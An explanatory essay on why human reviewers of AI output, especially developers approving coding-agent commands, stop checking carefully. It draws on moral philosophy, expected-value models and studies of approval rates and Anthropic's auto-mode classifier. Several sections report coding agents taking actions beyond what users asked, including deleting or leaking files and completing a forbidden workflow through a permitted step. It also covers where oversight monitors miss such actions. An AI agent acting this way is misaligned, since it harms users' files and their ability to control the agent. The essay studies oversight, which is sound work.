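# Why reviewers of AI outputs stop checking carefully when no single check seems to matter

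## What reviewers of AI outputs do, and why one check can seem to make no difference

Many organisations now let an AI system do some work and then ask a person to approve or reject the result before it takes effect. The person may be a programmer accepting changes to a codebase, a lawyer signing a brief or a doctor confirming the reading of a scan. This arrangement is usually called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary.

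A hypothetical caseworker in a benefits office receives about eighty draft decisions a day from an AI system that reads applications for a housing allowance. She can open the applicant's file before approving or rejecting each draft. If she approves, the letter goes out that night; if she rejects, a colleague decides the claim by hand. Comparing a draft with the file takes about six minutes, while pressing approve takes a second. Nearly all the drafts are right. After some weeks she notices that opening the file almost never changes whether she approves, and she starts to open fewer files.

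Governments rely heavily on human reviewers. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills, that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Green argued that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems while they are in use. These include many systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match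 before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, a benefits office could comply with every item on the list and still employ a caseworker who doesn't open the file, because the two articles mostly concern what a reviewer is able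 to do.

### The inefficacy problem

The reviewer thinks that opening this file will almost certainly change nothing. Moral philosophers have long argued over a problem with the same structure. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Julia Nefsky (2023) calls it the problem of collective impact or, following others, the inefficacy problem. It arises when people would avoid or reduce some serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, but one person's making that choice "on any given occasion" does not seem to make a difference itself. It is then unclear what reason anyone has to make the choice. Nefsky's everyday examples are shopping and travel. Fewer car journeys would make climate change less severe, but it is hard to believe that taking the bus to work today would.

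The second condition requires only that the single act seem to make no difference. Some philosophers respond to the problem by arguing that this appearance is false and the act does make a difference, or might. So a case can belong here even if no one has settled whether the act makes a difference.

The reviewer can reason this way about her place among her colleagues and about each draft she handles. Suppose the agency employs a hundred caseworkers. If most of them read carefully, far fewer wrong refusals reach applicants, and the agency learns where its system goes wrong. But whether she reads carefully seems to make no difference to the agency's overall performance. She also handles 17,600 drafts in a working year of 220 days. If she reads most of the files, she will catch a good number of errors, but whether she reads the one in front of her seems not to matter.

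The second fit stretches Nefsky's statement a little, since her first condition refers to enough people and here there is only one. The caseworker also cannot defend herself as a commuter can, by pointing out that other people will drive whatever she does, because the future checks are her own. She could try to settle all those checks at once by adopting a policy, meaning a standing intention to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of occasion arises. But if her reason for skipping this file is good, it looks equally good for each later file, so she can skip the whole year's queue one file at a time without ever deciding to stop checking.

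A manager might reply that the caseworker should read the file because checking is her job, whether or not it affects the outcome. Nefsky would call this a non-instrumental answer, one that gives a reason for acting without claiming that the act does anything for the outcome. She argues that such answers cannot solve the problem by themselves. If the caseworker is told to read the file as her part in the agency's effort to get decisions right, but reading it is useless to that effort, it is hard to see why it should count as her part. If she is told to read it to show concern for the applicants, she could show concern just as well in another way, such as a kind note in the letter, so this gives her no reason to read the file in particular. Other philosophers disagree, including Wieland and van Oeveren, who think that taking part in a group that does good is reason enough. Nefsky's article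 is a reply to them.

Unlike Nefsky's shoppers, paid reviewers have agreed to do the work, and an agreement may bind them whether or not each act under it is useful. That seems right, but it mostly shifts the question to the employer, who has to decide whether to pay for six minutes of reading that nearly always ends in the same click.

### Three ways a check can seem idle

A check can seem to make no difference in several quite different situations, and an answer that works for one may fail for another. An act is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it.

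In a rare-trigger case, most single acts change nothing, but a few change a great deal. Of the caseworker's two hundred draft decisions, 199 are sound. The other refuses a family an allowance they are owed, and if she approves it without reading it, they won't receive the money.

In an imperceptible-share case, each act adds an amount too small for anyone to notice. The standard example is Drops of Water, which Nefsky takes from Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart bound for ten thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert. If most of them pour, the men's suffering ends, but a single pint gives each man only about one extra drop, which he probably couldn't feel. A reviewer is in a similar position when scoring chatbot answers from one to five for a company that averages many thousands of such scores. One careless score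 changes the average too little for anyone to detect.

In a redundancy case, the outcome seems settled because other people or machines also check. For example, a programmer approves an AI-written change knowing that automated tests will run on it and a senior colleague will review it afterwards. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches creates such a case by law, since the two people confirming a match each know that the other is also checking it.

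The cases differ in what the reviewer doesn't know or doesn't believe. The caseworker in the benefits office accepts that some file will matter but can't tell which. The worker scoring chatbot answers may doubt that any single score matters, and the programmer's check matters only if everyone else misses the error. Real review queues combine these cases. If a quality team rechecks a sample of the caseworker's approvals, and the developer also uses those approvals to retrain the system, each approval fits all three.

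### When a check is worth its cost

We can state the caseworker's question more exactly with four variables. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *k* the resources the check takes, measured in the same units as *L*.

If she approves without looking, the expected loss (the loss weighted by its chance) is *pL*. If she checks, some errors still slip past her, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and she has also spent *k*. Checking comes out ahead when *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *k* is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to:

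*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose one draft in 200 is wrong, a careful reading finds six errors in ten, and a wrong refusal costs €2,000, counting the lost allowance and the appeal. The reading takes six minutes of the reviewer's time, which costs €4 at €40 an hour. The expected loss it prevents, *pdL*, is 0.005 × 0.6 × 2,000, or €6, which is €2 more than the check costs. If the system improves until one draft in 500 is wrong, *pdL* falls to €2.40 and the check is no longer worth its cost. The check breaks even when one draft in 300 is wrong.

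With the first set of figures, and if errors fall at random, about two days in three have no wrong drafts. Over the year there are still around 88 wrong drafts, and careful reading would catch about 53. These numbers illustrate both of Nefsky's conditions.

The rule ignores the harm of wrongly rejecting a good draft, and it treats this check as the last one. If a colleague also checks the draft, *pdL* overstates what this check achieves, because the colleague would have found some of the same errors. In an imperceptible-share case, the worker doubts that one bad score causes any loss, so *L* is uncertain. Philosophers also disagree about whether expected value is the right guide to acts of this kind.

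Reviewers also act on their own estimates of *p* and *L* rather than the true values. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, argues that real verification takes far more effort than clicking approve, so once the harm from an overlooked bug "feels remote", it is rational to skim, even for people who mean to be careful. But the harm can feel more or less remote than it is. A caseworker who never hears about the families she wrongly refused will underestimate *p* and *L*, perhaps sincerely.

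### Not looking, and not being able to see

Reviewers miss errors for many reasons, and only some involve diligence, which here means giving an item enough attention to find an error that could be found. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, meaning she can take an action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see what to do. She also needs enough self-control to decide on that action and carry it through, and intentions that fit the role, meaning she wants to reduce the risk.

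Failures of the first two can look exactly like carelessness from outside. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how the algorithm was applied. Closer attention from the group would have changed nothing. Nor would it help a caseworker who sees the draft but has no access to the file, or one who has twenty seconds for each draft. At six minutes each, her eighty drafts already fill an eight-hour day. If the queue doubled, half the files would stay unopened, however conscientious she was. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting the load on reviewers, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds their capacity. *The safety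 failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while actual control weakens.

In the rule, skill, time and evidence limit how high *d* can be, and diligence determines how close the reviewer gets to that limit. Authority determines whether finding the error prevents the loss. A fair test for lack of diligence is whether the same person, with the same file and the same amount of time, would have found the error if she had looked.

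Self-control is the awkward one of the four because a person can become inattentive without deciding to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Two patterns of this sort come up often in writing about AI review.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use that output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that the bias is especially likely when the system works well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". Expertise does not seem to remove the bias. The EDPS describes a 2023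 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The AI Act names automation bias and requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on the companies providing the systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

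Approval fatigue is the decline of attention as approval requests accumulate. The term comes from computer security, and the AI company Anthropic applies it to its programming assistant, Claude Code, which by default asks permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this effect of repeated requests as separate from automation bias. Either can occur without the other, since a reviewer can over-trust the system from the first request, or distrust it and still approve by reflex after hundreds of requests.

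A log of approvals does not show which of these is at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. So even an approval rate as high as the 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* could result from any of these, or from careful people reviewing requests that were nearly all harmless.

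It is also compatible with the caseworker's reasoning, which is neither bias nor fatigue. She might be well rested and estimate the system's error rate correctly. Shorter queues and regular breaks would help a tired reviewer, but they would not change her reasoning, because she is still able to check and thinks she has no reason to.

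## Developers approving the commands of coding agents

Programmers who supervise coding agents face the caseworker's question many times an hour. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by taking a long series of steps on its own, such as reading and editing files, running tests and issuing shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions that can also delete files, install programs or send data to another machine. A permission prompt stops the agent before one of these steps and shows the developer the proposed command or file change to approve or reject. Some tools also let the developer approve a command and not be asked again about others of that kind.

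According to Anthropic, developers have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day in response to approval prompts. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of working faster.

A developer who spends 15 seconds on each of a hundred prompts loses 25 minutes a day. At the caseworker's €40 an hour, each reading costs about €0.17. Suppose one command in 10,000 would do damage and a reading catches half of those. Reading is then worth its cost under the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *k* only if the damage averages more than about €3,300. Losing a scratch file would cost far less than that, while losing a company's customer database would cost far more. It can therefore be reasonable to approve some commands without reading them carefully, but the developer has to look at each command at least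 briefly to know whether it is one of them.

### Approvals, plans and standing rules

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; in March it had put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code outlines what it intends to do, compared with 3% of its individual requests.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command, and another 43% whose rules allow a general-purpose tool such as Python. The latter rules are hardly narrower, since a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. About 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions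 began with prompts off.

An allow-rule is easier to interpret than an approval. Someone who writes one has decided that checking a whole class of commands isn't worth the interruption. Someone who clicks approve might have read the command carefully. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a flawless reviewer still approves 99.9% of them, and Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. To find out whether people are reading, a researcher has to see how they respond to a command the researcher knows is dangerous.

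### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

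Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a language model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The sample is large enough that chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear what the figure measures. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking poor. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose there. The study changed only the words on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran, and a tester who guessed this would have been right to click approve. In the rule's terms, *L* was close to zero. On the other hand, people usually take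 more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

The fall from 17% to 5% also calls for caution, because Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest to begin with. Anthropic also does not report the share of harmless commands that testers refused. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, so without that number it is hard to tell how much of the later 5% reflects testers reading the commands.

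The study is good evidence that most of these testers were not reading the command, but much weaker evidence of how often developers would refuse it if their own files were at stake.

### A classifier in place of the approver

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to approve actions. In the design Anthropic described in March, reading files and editing files inside the project need no approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about those. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to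 asking the user.

In the March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In its August announcement, it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

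Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users choose their own mode, and may choose differently for different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

Human review after the classifier would have added little in the tester study. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier let through. Those 6 were about one in twenty of the 116 commands the classifier missed, and catching them would have raised the total from 937 to 943. The testers did not know about the classifier, and a developer who did might look even less closely.

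### Losses that people reported, and errors they missed while looking

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Failures of user review were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. A few reports fell into both groups. Of the 290 reports, 168 involved mistakes by the model and 218 involved weaknesses in the surrounding software.

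Most of the review failures in public complaints began when developers chose to run the agent without warnings, not when a tired person clicked past one. Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice to the alternative, which was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The complaints cannot show how often approval fails, because developers don't usually report the times they read a prompt and stopped a deletion.

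People also miss errors when they are looking for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology firm, each with twelve employees. The agent browsed the web rather than writing software, but the reviewers' job was similar because they had to judge its work from a trace, the step-by-step record of its actions. In one task the agent had to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed.

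In the second study, participants judged finished work. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Accuracy on wrong answers was lowest, at 39%, when participants saw a flowchart of that process. It was 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the designs were tested on different tasks. In the third study, accuracy was 77% with a new interface built around the checklist and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference too small to mean much in a group of twelve. Confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. For these participants, *d* was low even though they spent nearly four minutes on each task, so inattention of the kind in Anthropic's study is unlikely to be the main problem.

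### Four explanations

A developer might approve a dangerous command for at least four reasons. She may be habituated, meaning that her response to the approval prompt has faded because it keeps appearing without consequence. She may read the prompt but not understand what the command does. She may think little is at stake. Or she may believe, like the caseworker, that this particular check will not change anything.

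Developers' own accounts support habituation as an explanation. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default, though 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The decline within Anthropic's sessions is also consistent with habituation. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so habit formed during the session cannot fully explain the approvals, though testers may have had the habit before they started.

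In one experiment, people who received fewer approval prompts did not answer them more carefully. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action separately. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11, yet the share of unwanted actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the result is only modest evidence against habituation, the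 explanation that people check less carefully because they see so many prompts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour output of that kind. The proposed remedies include breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, and planted errors, with rest or retraining for reviewers who miss them.

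Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions across a plan that is still unfolding. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI and automation. Lost skill would lower the best *d* a reviewer could reach, but it develops over months or years, so it can't explain a drop between the start and end of one session.

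The case for incomprehensible prompts is stronger than I would expect from the approval figures alone, because it rests on what commands are.

The effect of a command often depends on more than its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approval for coding agents, gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine instruction to delete old build files and rebuild a program. Whether it is harmless or destructive in a given workspace depends on how the project's files define "clean". Automated approvers that judged only the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts.

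Other requests look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

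In one experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed twelve requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. A fourth display arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, and approvals fell to 24%, though its advantage over the third display is statistically uncertain. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth display and 16 with the conventional prompt, so a better *d* came with roughly double the *k*. Approval of safe requests also fell, from 92% to 86%.

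These volunteers made only twelve decisions, and half the requests deserved refusal, so neither long repetition nor the rarity of bad items (which makes people miss them) can explain the 55%. Poor information probably explains much of it, but is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's testers, because the command they reviewed was meant to be obviously dangerous.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers check less carefully when the stakes are low. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and some interviewees relax when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little harm. Both practices follow the rule. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that those working on safety-critical systems approved six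 of seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents.

Wu and colleagues report that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, so carelessness alone does not explain the habit. These developers may be relying on the later code review to catch mistakes, but it can miss some, such as a command that leaks a password without leaving a trace in the code.

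The belief that a check will not matter predicts the same decline in attention over a session as habituation does, but none of these studies measured it. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from repeated outcomes, puts the chance that the next command is harmful at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones, for someone who starts with no idea of the rate. The chance is one in 7 after five harmless commands and one in 52 after fifty. A developer with real files at risk should still spend fifteen seconds checking when the chance of damage is one in 52. A tester with nothing to lose has little reason to check, so her falling attention could be a sensible response to the harmless commands she has seen.

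### What the rejected plans suggest, and how to test it

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they do not approve everything put in front of them. General trust in the agent or general tiredness would presumably affect how they review plans as well as commands. This suggests that people look when looking is likely to change something. Rejecting a plan redirects an hour of work, and rejections are common enough for users to see that the check matters. Consistent with this, 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it is about to run a risky command.

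Each of the other explanations can also account for the gap. Plans arrive less often than prompts, so habit has less chance to form. They are written in ordinary language, and a bad one wastes time that the developer will notice. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. A user may reject a plan because she has thought of something she likes better, so a higher rejection rate need not mean closer attention.

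To separate these, researchers could have developers work on copies of their own projects, with software that intercepts any harmful command before it runs. They would vary four things at random and independently:

- how many harmless prompts come before the harmful one;
- whether the prompt shows the raw command or states its effect in plain words;
- whether the developer loses part of her fee if the command gets through;
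- what she knows about the chance that the next few commands include a harmful one.

They would also count refusals of harmless commands, to distinguish developers who were paying attention from those who were suspicious of commands in general. About a hundred developers in each group would normally be enough to tell a refusal rate of 5% from one of 17%.

The last item matters most for the inefficacy problem. After fifty harmless prompts, the researchers could truthfully tell half the developers that one of the next ten commands is harmful. The other half would get an equally conspicuous notice about something irrelevant, since any interruption might break a habit. If refusals rose sharply only in the informed group, those developers had been able to check all along but had seen no reason to. If refusals rose equally in both groups, habit would be the better explanation. If refusals rose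 in neither group until the prompt stated the command's effect, the developers had not understood what they were approving.

A smaller experiment could test the contrast with plans directly by showing the same harmful step, such as deleting the only backup, to some developers as a line in a plan and to others as a permission prompt. If both groups refused it equally often, the gap between 39% and 3% would mostly reflect the quality of the plans and commands rather than how closely people read them.

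## Checking one AI-drafted brief and the expected value of a single check

A developer looking at a permission prompt usually has only a rough idea of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Both are easier to estimate for a short factual document. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a one-page brief that gives revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all, from their quarterly filings. Writing it by hand takes ninety minutes. Two analysts each start from an AI draft. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and sends it off after six minutes with the same two figures still wrong.

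The second analyst may still have made a reasonable choice, depending on how often such drafts are wrong, how long an error takes to find and how much harm a wrong figure does later. Lijo combines these factors in a mathematical model of checking. Lijo is an independent researcher who wrote the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, but the proofs behind this part are short and anyone who knows some calculus can verify them.

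### How long to look

The rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *k* assumes that a check takes a fixed amount of time and has a fixed chance of success. In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses how long to look, and *d* grows with the time she spends. *L* and *k* are both in minutes, so *k* is the length of the check.

If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average (κ is the Greek letter kappa). Lijo borrows the search law from naval research of the 1940s. Someone who looks steadily, with no better idea of where the target is, has the same chance of finding it in each new minute as in the last. This gives

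*d* = 1 − e^(−*k*/κ)

so a reviewer who looks for κ minutes finds 63% of the errors, and one who looks for twice as long finds 86%. Repairing an error she finds takes *R* minutes. An error that escapes costs *L* minutes of somebody's time later on.

An extra minute of checking helps only if the draft contains an error that she hasn't found yet and she finds it in that minute. At the start, this happens at a rate of *p*/κ per minute, and each find saves *L* − *R*, because she repairs the error now instead of leaving someone to deal with it later. If *p*(*L* − *R*)/κ is less than one, even the first minute costs more than it saves. Checking therefore pays only when

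*p* > κ/(*L* − *R*)

Above that threshold, each further minute is worth less than the one before, since she has probably already found any error there was. She should stop when the next minute would save exactly one minute, which happens at

*k* = κ × ln(*p*(*L* − *R*)/κ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *L* at 600, so that an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the best check lasts about 4.3 minutes and finds 58% of the errors. It saves an expected 6.8 minutes, for a net gain of 2.5.

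A ten-minute check of the same draft would save 10.2 minutes, so it would also barely satisfy the simpler rule. The first 4.3 minutes of checking save 6.8 minutes, while the last 5.7 save only 3.4. A reviewer who considers only a thorough check or none may therefore miss the best option, a short check.

### Faster but not cleaner

Applying the formula to AI systems of different quality gives an odd result.

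| Drafts with an error (*p*) | Best checking time | Errors found (*d*) | Briefs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

When the drafts improve from 20% wrong to 1% wrong, the reviewer saves fifteen minutes a brief, but the client receives just as many wrong briefs as before. In both cases she checks until the chance that a brief still contains a hidden error falls to 0.85%, when another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. She reaches that point sooner with a better AI system. The client receives fewer wrong briefs only when *p* falls below that threshold, and by then the reviewer no longer checks at all.

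To send out fewer wrong briefs while still checking, she needs errors that are easier to find. Suppose each figure in the draft links to the line of the filing it came from, and κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5. With *p* at 2%, the best check then takes 3.9 minutes and the share of wrong briefs halves to 0.42%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, similarly recommends that buyers ask a vendor whether the system can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is. It adds that a tool can be worthwhile even if people review everything, provided that checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when the AI copies fields from a form. Where checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision, full review removes the gain.

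The last column is exactly constant only under assumptions like Lijo's. The model allows one error per draft and no false alarms, and the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. If she instead stops as soon as she finds an error, 0.60% of briefs go out wrong when *p* is 30%, and 0.84% when *p* is 2%, so better drafts lead to slightly more wrong briefs. The figure also varies under other search laws. The weaker claim still holds that a careful reviewer will use much of an improvement in accuracy to save time.

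Lijo also holds κ fixed as drafts improve, which is doubtful for human reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can become more expensive. It also cites a finding that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as AI accuracy improves. Suppose drafts improve from 10% wrong to 2% wrong, but the remaining errors take ten minutes to find instead of five. The threshold doubles to 1.7%, and the best check shrinks to about a minute and a half. Even with better drafts and a reviewer who checks for the best length of time, 1.7% of briefs then go out wrong, up from 0.85%.

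People seem to respond to the quantities in the formula. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. But they presumably respond to the loss they would bear themselves. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse workers who decide rationally how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to verify its output, but whose employer faces different consequences than they do. They show that small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to an abrupt switch from checking to not checking, and that better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output.

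The brief shows how large that gap can be. If an escaped error takes up 600 minutes of the firm's time but only an awkward hour of the analyst's, her personal threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At 2% she won't check, although the firm would want her to spend 4.3 minutes. Her arithmetic is correct for her own *L*, but the result might change if she bore more of the firm's loss.

### The cost of trusting the draft too much

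A reviewer who gets *p* wrong will check for the wrong length of time. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but she believes that only 1% do. She checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and appears 11.5 minutes faster, while 8.5% of her briefs go out wrong instead of 0.85%. The additional errors cost 45 minutes per brief, so her over-trust loses 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo's general formula for the loss, when the reviewer believes errors are *m* times rarer than they are and still does some checking, is

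κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

A manager who records only how long each brief takes will see her as the more productive analyst.

Lijo concludes that people should err on the side of distrust, because overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes a brief. This is good advice when errors are common, but not near the threshold. When *p* is 2%, a reviewer who believes it is 0.2% doesn't check and loses the 2.5 minutes that the best check would have gained, while one who believes it is 20% checks for nearly 16 minutes and loses 7. In this example, underestimating *p* tenfold loses more time than overestimating it tenfold only when *p* is above about 3%.

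The evidence that people over-trust AI in this sense is ambiguous. Lijo re-analyses a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them answered correctly. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% answered correctly. The time saved was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The published data don't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or, like Anthropic's testers, had little to lose in an experiment, in which case checking little was sensible.

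### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the theory by controlling what the reviewer believed. Each reviewer was a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking briefs that a smaller Claude model had drafted from filings made after the models' training data were collected. Lijo left some drafts alone and put one wrong figure into others, such as a number from an earlier quarter or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions were to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

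When the instructions stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but almost always checked either every figure or none. The formula gives a smooth curve instead. At 2%, three-quarters of the reviews had no lookups. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing were about equally good, 54% of the reviews covered every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so at 5% one lookup would have saved nearly four minutes a brief compared with either extreme.

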